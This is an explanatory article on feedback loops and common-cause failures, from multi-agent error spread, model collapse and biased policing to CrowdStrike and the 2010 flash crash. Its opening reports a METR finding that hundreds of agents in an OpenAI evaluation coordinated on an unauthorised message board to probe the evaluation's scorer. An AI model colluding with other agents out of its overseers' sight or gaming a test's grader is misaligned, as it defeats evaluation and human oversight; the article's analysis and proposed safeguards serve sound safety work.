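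METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

Participation may have spread through positive feedback, with agents that joined posting messages that drew in others, who then posted more. This is plausible given the amount of communication, nearly 60 messages or files per agent.

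But agents in the same evaluation may also have decided separately to join the attack. METR thought that the attack was mainly meant to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, and many agents could have had that aim without hearing it from others. The shared aim would then be a common cause, and the message board would have helped agents coordinate but not persuaded them to take part. About 500 agents used the board without joining the attack, so access to the board was evidently not enough to make an agent join.

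The totals alone can't show whether feedback or a common cause led agents to join. The order of events would be more informative. If agents usually joined soon after reading a participant's message, and similar agents that had not read one seldom joined, that would support feedback. If agents joined at about the same rate whatever they had read, a common cause would be more likely.

In either case, OpenAI had not intended these agents to work as a group. A safety assessment that treated them as 1,200 separate agents would have missed what they could do together.

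### Keeping errors from spreading

Xie and colleagues designed a tracking layer that checks messages as they pass between agents. It splits each message into individual claims and compares them with a record of confirmed claims. Claims that agree with the record go through. If a claim contradicts the record, the layer returns the message to its sender with the evidence and a request to rewrite it. The layer can label uncertain claims and let them through, check only those from influential agents, or check them all.

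A record of where claims came from would also help with false confirmation. In the drug trial example, the reviewer could use it to see that the number of patients in both documents came from the same agent.

The researchers tested the layer on three frameworks with planted claims.

| How the layer treats uncertain claims | Final results free of the planted claim | Usable results free of the claim | Tokens per such usable result |
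|---|---|---|---|
| Labels them | 89% | 88% | 21,000 |
| Checks those from influential agents | 93% | 91% | 31,000 |
| Checks all | 94% | 93% | 58,000 |

The paper's figure for how often the layer prevents final spread, "in at least 89% of runs", is the average for the lightest setting. In one test with LangGraph, that setting succeeded only 58% of the time. Checking claims from influential agents raised the success rate to 86%, which fits the earlier finding that errors starting with LangGraph's central agent are especially dangerous. The averages also include plainly worded claims, which seldom spread even without protection.

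Finding an error helped little unless the layer could also stop it. When the researchers removed its ability to block messages and send them back, only 3% of final results were free of the claim, compared with 2% with no protection. Asking each agent to review its own message before sending it worked in 32% of runs. Two other safeguards kept the claim out of more than three-quarters of final results, but mostly by disrupting the work, and fewer than one in six of those runs produced a result that was both usable and free of the claim.

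The layer depends on a reliable reference to check claims against. Xie and colleagues built a knowledge base for their tests, but a company may have no such reference for a new project. If a false claim enters the record as confirmed, the layer will let repetitions of it through and may reject corrections. The error can then spread from the record to every agent.

A limit on messages or tokens would have ended the conversation between Ash and Flux, at the risk of cutting off useful work. Tracking facts would not have ended it, because the problem was not a false claim. Owners could also require their own approval before an agent starts a task with no end date. When agents are supposed to work alone, operators need to plan for isolation and also monitor whether the agents communicate, since isolation in the OpenAI evaluation was planned but not achieved.

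Using fewer agents is sometimes the cheapest protection. Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents tended to bring little or no benefit once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks. Their statistical model explained only a little over a third of the variation in results, so the 45% figure is a rough guide. But when each step of a job depends on the last, a company should at least test a single agent before paying for a team and the checks needed to keep its members from misleading one another.

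## What happens when a system's outputs become its later inputs?

The errors in the previous section spread while agents worked on a single job. An error can last much longer if somebody saves a tool's output and later treats it as evidence. For example, a bank may train next year's credit model on the loans that this year's model approved.

A system's output may change events, as when a forecast of a bank run persuades people to withdraw their money. In other cases it may change only what gets recorded, as when police find more drugs in a district because they search it more often. Either way, people may mistake the new data for independent confirmation of the output that helped produce them.

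### Predictions that change what they predict

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. In their example, a bank charges a customer more interest because its model predicts a high risk of default, and the higher payments make default more likely.

Suppose that 10% of a group of customers would default at the lowest interest rate, and that each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the real risk. If the bank predicts 10%, then 15% default. It retrains the model on this result and predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. The rate settles at

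10%/(1 − 0.5) = 20%,

which is the formula for a loop gain of 0.5.

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces does not change it. The bank's model is stable at 20%, where its predictions are correct. But the predictions cause half of the defaults, and checking their accuracy would not reveal this.

A performatively optimal model has the lowest possible error once its effect on the data is included. It may differ from the stable model, and it need not be better for the people concerned. Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads is 60% plus a quarter of the amount by which the predicted chance exceeds 50%. A stable model predicts 63.3% and is right. If a model instead predicts 70%, heads come up 65% of the time. That prediction is wrong, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.230 instead of 0.232) because lopsided outcomes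 are easier to predict.

Repeated retraining may never settle on a stable prediction. If a traffic app predicts that a road will be clear, enough drivers may take that road to cause a jam. The app is then retrained on that data and predicts a jam, so drivers stay away and the road is clear again.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a single stable model if

*εβ*/*γ* < 1.

Here *ε* limits how far the data shift when the model changes by a given amount, and *β*/*γ* limits how far the best-fitting model then moves in response. This ratio is small when the error changes smoothly (low *β*) and curves steeply upwards on either side of the best fit (high *γ*). The product *εβ*/*γ* is therefore an upper limit on the loop gain. If it is 1 or more, some systems never settle, though others still do. The proof doesn't directly cover most neural networks, whose error curves are less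 regular.

Retraining can settle on a model that performs badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the stable model it reaches has the highest possible error. On the separate problem of reaching a stable model, *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) showed that retraining settles in a wider range of cases if it also uses data from earlier rounds. For example, a traffic app that learned from both clear and jammed days might predict moderate traffic, and drivers would spread out.

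### Patrols that follow recorded crime

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies a feedback loop between crime records and patrols. In its basic model, a police department has one patrol and two districts. The patrol finds a crime on 10% of visits to district A and 11% of visits to district B. The department sends the patrol to each district with a probability proportional to the crimes recorded there, and it records crimes only where the patrol goes. The researchers aim to divide patrols in proportion to crime, which would give B 52.4% of them.

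A simpler version shows why B gets more than that. Suppose the department has many patrols and divides them each month according to the previous month's records. It starts with an equal division, so B has 1.1 times as many recorded crimes as A and receives 52.4% of the next month's patrols. That is the right share, but B now has more patrols than A and each still finds 1.1 times as much crime, so the ratio of B's patrols to A's grows by a factor of 1.1 every month.

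| Time since the equal division | B's share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 52.4% |
| 1 year | 76% |
| 2 years | 91% |
| 4 years | 99% |

In Ensign's basic model, where the department never discards old records, B provably receives all the patrols eventually, but with such similar crime rates this would take extremely long. If the districts start with equal records and we ignore chance, A's records must grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion before B receives 90% of patrols. Early luck matters much more in practice. If the crime rates are equal and each district starts with one recorded crime, every long-run division of patrols is equally likely.

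Giving more weight to recent crimes, as the commercial program PredPol did, speeds up the feedback. Ensign and colleagues tested this using police records and estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, from an earlier simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. The district with the most recorded crime should have received 56.7% of the patrols split between it and the district with the second most. In a model that gradually discarded old records, that district received all the patrols. In simulations of PredPol, the split varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right level.

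The proposed correction discards each record with a probability equal to the share of patrols sent to its district. Suppose 90 patrols go to B and 10 to A. On average they find 9.9 crimes in B and 1 in A. The department keeps 10% of B's records and 90% of A's, which leaves 0.99 and 0.9, the correct ratio of 11 to 10. In the Oakland simulations, this brought the division close to the right level. The correction works only if both districts still get some patrols and those patrols find crime at its true rate.

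Crime reports from residents also weaken the loop, because they don't depend on where patrols go. If reports and patrol findings have equal weight and both reflect the true crime rates, Ensign's formula gives B 53.6% of patrols, barely more than it should have. With crime rates of 10% and 20%, the formula gives the higher-crime district 73% of patrols instead of 67%.

Ensign and colleagues tested the feedback loop and their correction only in simulations, so their results do not show how strong the feedback is in real policing. Real crime reports are also less reliable than the researchers assumed, because reporting varies by area and type of crime. A district whose residents seldom call the police will look safer in the reports than it is. The researchers still expect runaway feedback under these conditions but warn that their correction might no longer work.

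### Model collapse

AI models that generate text or images can create a similar loop, because developers may train later models on the output of earlier ones. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues call the resulting loss of information over successive generations of models "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). Rare material usually disappears first, and the output of later models may bear little resemblance to the original data.

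This can happen even with a bell curve. Draw 100 numbers from a normal distribution with a variance of 1, fit a new normal distribution to them, draw 100 numbers from that, and repeat. The spread of a sample around its own average tends to be slightly too small, because the average moves towards whichever numbers happened to come up. For *n* numbers, the expected variance is (*n* − 1)/*n* of the true value. With 100 numbers it shrinks by 1% per generation, and after 100 generations it is

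0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the original.

Statisticians can remove this bias by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* when they calculate the variance. The average variance over many chains then stays at 1, but the variance of a typical chain still shrinks. After 100 generations, about half the chains have a variance below 0.36, while a few have variances large enough to keep the average at 1. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that, with samples of at least three numbers, the variance of a single chain goes to zero with probability one. A developer has only one chain, so a stable average over many chains is of little help.

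Rare items can disappear in a single generation. A word that makes up one in a thousand words has a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of 100 words. If the next model can produce only words from its sample, a missing word cannot return in later generations.

Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text and then trained each new generation on text generated by the previous one. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly. Their method of generating text favoured likely wording, which probably sped up the loss of variety.

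Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers usually add new data to old data instead of replacing it. They trained small language models on simple children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the previous set, the error on the original stories rose. When they kept the original stories and all later ones, the error stayed level or fell. The larger training set does not fully explain this result, because models trained on equally large sets of purely synthetic stories still got worse.

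A simple statistical model shows why error keeps growing when each generation's data replace the last, but levels off when data accumulate. With replacement, each generation adds a new random error of about the same size. With accumulation, the *i*th batch is only 1/*i* of the total, so it adds about 1/*i*² as much squared error as the first. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds *π*²/6, so the total squared error stays below about 1.64 times that of the first generation.

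| Training data for each generation | Error after 10 generations | After 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic batch only | 10 | 100 | None |
| Latest synthetic batch, larger each time | 2.9 | 5.2 | None |
| Original data and all later batches | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

*Approximate squared error, as a multiple of the first model's.*

Keeping the original data did not prevent all damage. In a test with face images, the error still rose slowly, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" children's stories, so the language experiment began with good-quality synthetic text.

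Later work has clarified what "bounded" damage means. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated synthetic data can still be worse than one trained only on real data. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser's result, because an error can stop falling while staying below a limit. *Position* (2025) notes that researchers define collapse differently, so the same result may count as collapse under one definition but not another.

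The source of synthetic data can matter more than its quantity. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another. A model collapses if data can reach it, directly or through other models, from a model that has no stable source. But a model trained entirely on synthetic data can remain stable if its supplier learns only from stable sources. Checking synthetic data can also reduce collapse if the checks are effective enough, according to a 2025 result by Feng and colleagues cited in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026). For example, a developer could keep only synthetic programs that pass their tests.

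The language models in the 2024 experiments had at most 125 million parameters (adjustable values), far fewer than commercial ones, and much of the later work is mathematical. This research gives developers good reason to keep their original data, but it doesn't show that any commercial model has collapsed.

### Biases that pass between people and AI

People can also be part of the loop, because they learn from a tool that learned from people. Glickman and Sharot tested this in experiments with 1,401 participants, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024).

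In the main experiment, 50 people briefly saw sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but the participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on these responses answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

Noise in the labels helps explain why the network exaggerated the bias. If 53% of the labels are "sad" and the faces give no clue to which ones, the best guess is always "sad". A network trained on random labels with this imbalance gave that answer every time. When the researchers used accurate labels and switched just enough of them to create the same imbalance, the network's bias stayed at 3 percentage points.

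Another 50 people then judged new sets of faces. After each answer, they saw the network's answer and could change their own. Before this exposure began, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. During it, the share of "more sad" among their initial answers in each trial, given before they saw the network's, averaged 56.3% and reached 61.4% in the last block of trials.

The researchers repeated the experiment with people in place of the network. The second group answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not significantly different from the first group. A third group, who saw the second group's answers, went from 50.6% to 51.5%, which could easily be chance. Participants changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the AI but only 11% of disagreements with a person. How the answers were labelled also mattered. People who thought the AI was a person ended at 55.3%, and people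 who saw human answers labelled as AI ended at 54.6%.

The first group's bias of about 3 points led to an average bias of about 6 points during the exposure, and about 11 in the last block, which suggests a loop gain of roughly two to four. But the researchers did not train a second network on the last group's answers, so they measured only one pass through the loop. They also did not test how long the drift lasted.

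The same process can improve people's judgement. When 120 participants estimated the percentage of dots moving to the right, an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points increased their own overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the researchers measured equally strong effects from both.

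Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When asked for a financial manager, it produced a white man 85% of the time. In an experiment with 100 people, those who saw these pictures went from choosing a white man as the probable financial manager 32% of the time to 38%. Those who saw abstract patterns showed no such increase. Glickman and Sharot repeated this result in a slightly different experiment, but independent replication would be stronger evidence.

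*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes hiring experiments in which people copied the racial preferences of a moderately biased system almost exactly, and resisted only when the bias was extreme. A moderate bias may therefore do more harm than an obvious one. The paper argues that these decisions then enter the data for the next model. This is plausible, but the hiring results concern only people's choices.

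Users' preferences could create another feedback loop. According to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, experiments published by Cheng and colleagues in 2026 found that flattering AI models made people less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict, yet people trusted and preferred these models. If developers train on users' ratings, this preference could make the next model more flattering. Dohnány and colleagues propose that chatbots and vulnerable users can reinforce each other's false beliefs over long conversations, but their work is a framework, not an experiment.

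### Breaking the loops

The bank in the first example could detect its loop by offering the lowest interest rate to a small random sample of customers, whatever their predicted risk. Checking its predictions wouldn't reveal the loop, because they are correct. If 10% of the sample default, compared with 20% of similar customers who pay more, the bank learns that its higher rates cause half of the defaults among those who pay them. The test would cost the bank some interest, but without it the bank might never discover this effect.

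A police department could assign some patrols at random and estimate crime rates only from what those patrols find. This removes the feedback, but it may be slow. If two districts had crime rates of 10% and 11%, the department would need about 15,000 random patrols in each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Until then, dividing patrols equally between the districts would be close to the right allocation. Surveys that ask residents whether they have been victims of crime provide a separate measurement, though they are less useful for crimes without an obvious victim.

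Keeping the original data protects a generative model because text written before such models existed can't contain their mistakes. Old data are much less useful to the police, whose records already reflect where earlier patrols went. Developers also need a continuing supply of new human writing, and some way to recognise it, because old text doesn't cover later events.

Records of where text came from would help distinguish generated text from human writing. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that the studies of collapse it reviews offer no procedure for judging an unlabelled collection of text. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that AI developers share the information needed to trace what their models have produced. Labels added when text is created could make sorting easier, but people may remove them or mix generated sentences with their own.

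Asking people for their own opinion before they see the AI's is not enough to keep their judgements independent. Glickman and Sharot's participants answered first every time, and their answers still drifted. A hospital that retrains a diagnostic tool on its doctors' readings of scans could therefore pass the tool's bias back to it, even if the doctors always read the scan before seeing the tool's output. Biopsy results would be better training data where they exist, and readings by doctors who do not use the tool would be the next best.

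## Why do many copies of one tool fail at the same time?

A doctor who reads scans without the hospital's diagnostic tool can catch its mistakes because she doesn't share them. Engineers rely on the same principle when they install a spare part or have several programs vote. Suppose three checkers each get 10% of cases wrong and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when two or three of them err:

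3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

If the checkers are copies of one tool and make mistakes on the same cases, their majority vote is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single checker, so the extra checkers don't improve accuracy.

In most real systems, checkers share some errors but not all. Suppose 5% of cases fool every checker, and each checker errs independently on a further 5%. A majority vote of three checkers is then wrong about 5.8% of the time. Adding more checkers brings the error rate closer to 5%, but never below it.

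*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) uses a formula for the number of independent votes that *N* correlated ones are worth:

*N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the average correlation between two voters' errors. If *ρ* is 0.3, eight votes count as 2.6, and no number of votes can count as more than 3.3.

### Programs written separately

Copies of a program share all its faults, as Ariane 5's backup unit shared the main unit's. Engineers have therefore tried having different people write each version from the same specification. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently.

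Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then all of them ran the same million tests. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, including two tests that eight programs failed.

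Programs from both universities shared these failures because their programmers had made the same mistakes in geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Some parts of the problem may be hard for everyone, or testing may catch unusual mistakes more easily, leaving the ones people tend to share.

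Some supporters of the technique criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Using students was a real limitation, although the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. The original conclusion was only that, although voting may still help, engineers cannot estimate its benefit by assuming that the programs fail independently.

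Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They tested 48 programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Voting still seemed to help a great deal, as the average program failed 387 times and the average group of three failed 131 times.

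The published counts show that most of this gain came from removing the errors of one very poor program, and that voting did little about a mistake many programs shared. The counts fit exactly if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 tests. The main shared mistake was to calculate the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. This accounts for an average of 157 failures per program, and voting reduced that average only to 131, because at least two members had the fault in 31% of groups. Voting removed almost all of the other 230 failures per program, but more than 200 of those came from the one poor program.

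### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file for its Falcon software to customers around the world. Falcon regularly receives small files like this one to help it recognise new kinds of attack. It runs in the core of Windows, where an error can stop the whole computer.

CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the company had defined one type of file with 21 fields, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20 values. Earlier files accepted anything in the 21st field, so the software never looked for a value there. When a new file required a particular value, the software tried to read an entry that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. The company's tests had also accepted anything in that field, and it had not released the file in stages.

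The CrowdStrike update affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). The crashes were a common-cause failure. Each machine crashed because of its own copy of the update file, so barriers between machines would not have helped. Sending the file to 1% of the machines first could have limited the initial crashes to about 85,000. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases.

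The disruption to airlines and hospitals was a cascade, because other work depended on the crashed machines. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reports that the outage halted airline services and disrupted healthcare, with effects that continued into the following week. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, largely because its crew-scheduling system could not keep up with the backlog of changes. Other big US airlines received the same file but recovered sooner, so the length of Delta's disruption also depended on its own systems. Hospitals postponed appointments and operations. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later reported disruptions at 759 US hospitals, although CrowdStrike disputed their method.

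### Algorithmic monoculture

CrowdStrike's customers shared a defect, but a shared tool can do harm even when it works as intended. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021) studied algorithmic monoculture, in which many organisations make decisions with the same algorithm. They showed that two firms can hire worse people when they share an algorithm, even if the algorithm is more accurate than either firm's own recruiters.

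Suppose two firms each hire one person from a long list with one outstanding candidate, and chance decides which firm chooses first. An algorithm ranks her first 65% of the time and second 8% of the time. Each firm's recruiters rank her first only half the time, but the two firms' recruiters judge independently of each other. Each firm is more likely to hire her if it uses the algorithm, whatever the other does. But if both use it, one of them hires her 73% of the time, compared with at least 75% if both rely on recruiters. This is because when the first firm's recruiters miss her, the second firm's recruiters make their own assessment.

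Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2022) studied whether sharing components makes different systems fail the same people. If five employers use the same tool and it wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants, all five may reject the same 10%. If they use five independent tools that each wrongly reject 15%, all five will reject only about one good applicant in 13,000. Bommasani and colleagues found that sharing training data reliably made such repeated failures more common. Sharing a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks, had less consistent effects.

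### Different models, similar mistakes

Employers can avoid monoculture by buying from different suppliers only if the suppliers' tools make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two large collections of multiple-choice answers. In one, which covered 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking among the wrong answers at random would give 33%. In the other, which covered 349 models and usually had more answers to choose from, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

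Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often when they were wrong. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A buyer who chooses the best model from each of several suppliers may therefore get less variety than expected.

Random guessing is a low baseline for comparison, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Errors in the tests can also make models look more alike. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found a question on which all 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and attributed such agreement to a flawed test. But bad questions probably don't explain most of the similarity. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.65 between two models' errors on estimation problems, using measures that limit the influence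 of extreme values. Only 5.5% of the answers in its key looked suspect, and removing them had little effect on the models' average errors. Unlike Kim and Garg's group, the paper found no clear sign that models from the same family were more alike.

Majority voting can't correct an error that most of the models share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

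Voting helped more in programming. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Combining five programs by voting raised the share that passed every test from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of that gain.

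Tools whose errors show little correlation on average can still all fail at once, and voting can't fix those errors. For example, if three checkers are each wrong half the time and no two have correlated errors, all three could be wrong together in as many as a quarter of cases or in none. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, therefore measured how often every model fails at once, since no method of choosing among their answers can succeed then. All 67 models missed the same 5.2% of mathematics problems, more than twice the share their pairwise correlations predicted. This result rests on only 17 problems, some of which may have had faulty answer keys.

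### When sharing is better

A very good shared tool can be better than several poor ones, even when the poor ones fail independently. A tool that is wrong 2% of the time is more accurate than a majority vote of three independent checkers that are each wrong 10% of the time, and it is cheaper. In the five-employer example, a good applicant passes the first screening at an average of 4.5 firms with the shared tool and 4.25 with the separate ones.

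Kim and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they simulated a job market with real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms using different language models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. If all the firms had used the same model, they would have interviewed the same quarter of applicants.

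But when each firm could hire only one person, a shared model did not reduce the number of jobs. The best applicants could choose among several offers, so those hired were on average happier with their employer. Firms got the best staff when they used the latest models. These were more accurate than a random selection of models, although their mistakes were more alike.

Sharing a tool is more dangerous when simultaneous failures do more harm than the same number spread over time. Suppose 1,000 hospitals share a system that fails one day in 1,000. If they instead used independent systems that failed twice as often, an average of two hospitals would be affected each day, and neighbouring hospitals could take their patients. More than ten hospitals would be affected on the same day less than once in 300 years. The shared system halves the number of failures, but about every three years it fails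 at all 1,000 hospitals at once, leaving no unaffected hospital to take patients.

Suppliers can also correct a shared tool once for everyone. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file in 78 minutes, which protected machines that had not yet received it. But crashed machines could not reliably download the correction. Staff had to repair each one by hand unless their organisation could automate the work, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. CrowdStrike says about 99% of its Windows software was back online ten days later.

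### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Traders who sell for the same reason lower the price and may give others a reason to sell, whereas hospitals that lose the same system don't make it fail again. Suppose 100 funds hold a share, and each would push its price down by 0.02 percentage points by selling. If all of them sell after a 1% fall, the price drops by another 2 points. If their selling points are instead spread evenly between 0% and 10%, a 1% fall prompts ten funds to sell, which lowers the price by another 0.2 points. Each further fall is one-fifth as large as the last (a loop gain of 0.2), so the total fall is only 1.25%. But funds with identical rules would not react to a 0.9% fall, so they would look safer than they are if only small falls had been observed.

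US share prices fell by about 5% within minutes on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, then recovered almost as quickly. In September 2010, two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published an account beginning with one large order. At 2:32 pm, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.

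High-speed traders bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised volume, so the program sold faster, even though the market had not absorbed its earlier sales. Because the program sold at 9% of trading volume, its sales could have kept growing by themselves if each contract it sold had changed hands more than 11 times a minute.

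Other buyers withdrew as prices fell. Many firms had set their systems to pause after unusual price movements. This is sensible for one firm, but if many do it, sellers are left with few buyers. Offers to buy E-mini contracts fell to less than 1% of their level that morning. At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's automatic safeguard stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned when trading resumed, and the price began to rise. Some individual shares kept falling for several minutes, and a few traded for a cent.

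The exchange disputed the emphasis on the large sell order, which made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. The seller also traded more than half of its contracts after the price had begun to recover. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-speed traders did not start the crash but made it worse. In 2015, US authorities accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to it with large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing deceptive orders, but his plea didn't establish how much he had contributed to the crash. The large sell order may have triggered the crash only because the market had too few willing buyers.

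### China's trading halts

A pause in trading can also speed up selling. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes if the main index moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7%. Falling prices triggered both halts on the first trading day, 4 January, and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

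The regulator said that the rule was not the main cause of the fall but had produced a "magnet effect". Investors who feared being unable to sell later had a reason to sell immediately, and their selling brought the index closer to the limit and made others more afraid. The rule was intended as negative feedback but apparently created positive feedback. Hui Chen and colleagues later showed in a mathematical model that a trading halt can have this effect even when investors are rational.

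Investors in China had other reasons to sell that week, including weak economic data, a falling currency and the expected end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. Still, comparing the two pauses suggests why Chicago's helped and China's may not have. Chicago's lasted five seconds, so nobody had to fear being unable to sell for the rest of the day. In China, the second limit was only two percentage points beyond the first, and reaching it closed the market. The US market-wide limits are further apart, at 7%, 13% and 20%. Trading stopped at the 7% limit four times in March 2020, and regulators kept the rule.

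### Does AI make traders act alike?

Financial regulators worry that AI could produce similar reactions on a larger scale, but most of the evidence so far concerns how firms use it. In a survey published by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in November 2024, 75% of the UK financial firms surveyed said they used AI. Only 2% of the uses involved fully autonomous decisions. A third of the uses came from outside suppliers, and the three most common model suppliers accounted for 44% of those named.

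In October 2024 the International Monetary Fund reported that investment funds run with AI replaced their holdings about once a month, while most other actively managed share funds took more than a year. Some AI-driven funds traded even more during the market turmoil of March 2020. This is consistent with herding, but frequent trading doesn't show that funds were selling the same assets for the same reasons.

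An experiment suggests that AI could also reduce herding. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee (2025) gave language models a trading task that researchers had previously given to people. The models relied more on their own information and followed the crowd less often than people did. Explicit instructions to maximise profit could lead them to herd when herding was profitable.

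The more serious outcomes are still hypothetical. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that widely shared models or data could lead firms to take similar positions and sell at the same time when markets are under stress. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, had described a similar risk in November 2024. In October 2025, it said that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI use and lacked data. None of these reports identified a market crash caused by this kind of AI-driven behavior.

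A list of which firms use which supplier would help regulators estimate the damage from an outage but would be weak evidence of herding. Models from different suppliers can make the same mistake, and two firms using the same model may trade differently if they give it different data and goals. Regulators could learn more by giving firms' systems the same imaginary bad news and comparing what they would sell. They would then need to repeat the test with the prices those sales would produce, because a system that holds its shares after the first fall may sell them after the second.

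## How do people and organisations strengthen or weaken a cascade?

People change with experience, whereas a trading program reacts to a fall in prices in the same way after ten quiet years as after one. Someone who supervises a reliable machine gets less practice at doing its job, and managers who have seen no accidents may decide they can do without some safeguards. Both changes can leave a system less able to stop the next fault.

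### When the backup gets out of practice

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers usually automate what they can of a job and leave the rest to people. Operators watch the machine during routine work, although people are bad at watching for long periods. They take over when something unusual happens, which is when the job is hardest and they have had little recent practice.

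On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had not trained to fly by hand at that altitude with unreliable speed readings. They stalled the aircraft, and it hit the sea less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) uses the crash as an example of what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for the failure of a system they only partly controlled.

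A system can become safer even as its operators lose skill. Suppose a machine fails once in 100 uses and its operator recovers from 90% of the failures, so one use in 1,000 ends badly. A better machine fails once in 1,000 uses, but the operator, now out of practice, recovers from only half of the failures. One use in 2,000 then ends badly, so the system is twice as safe, although the machine is ten times as reliable. The bigger danger is a long outage, when people must do all the work with skills they have seldom used.

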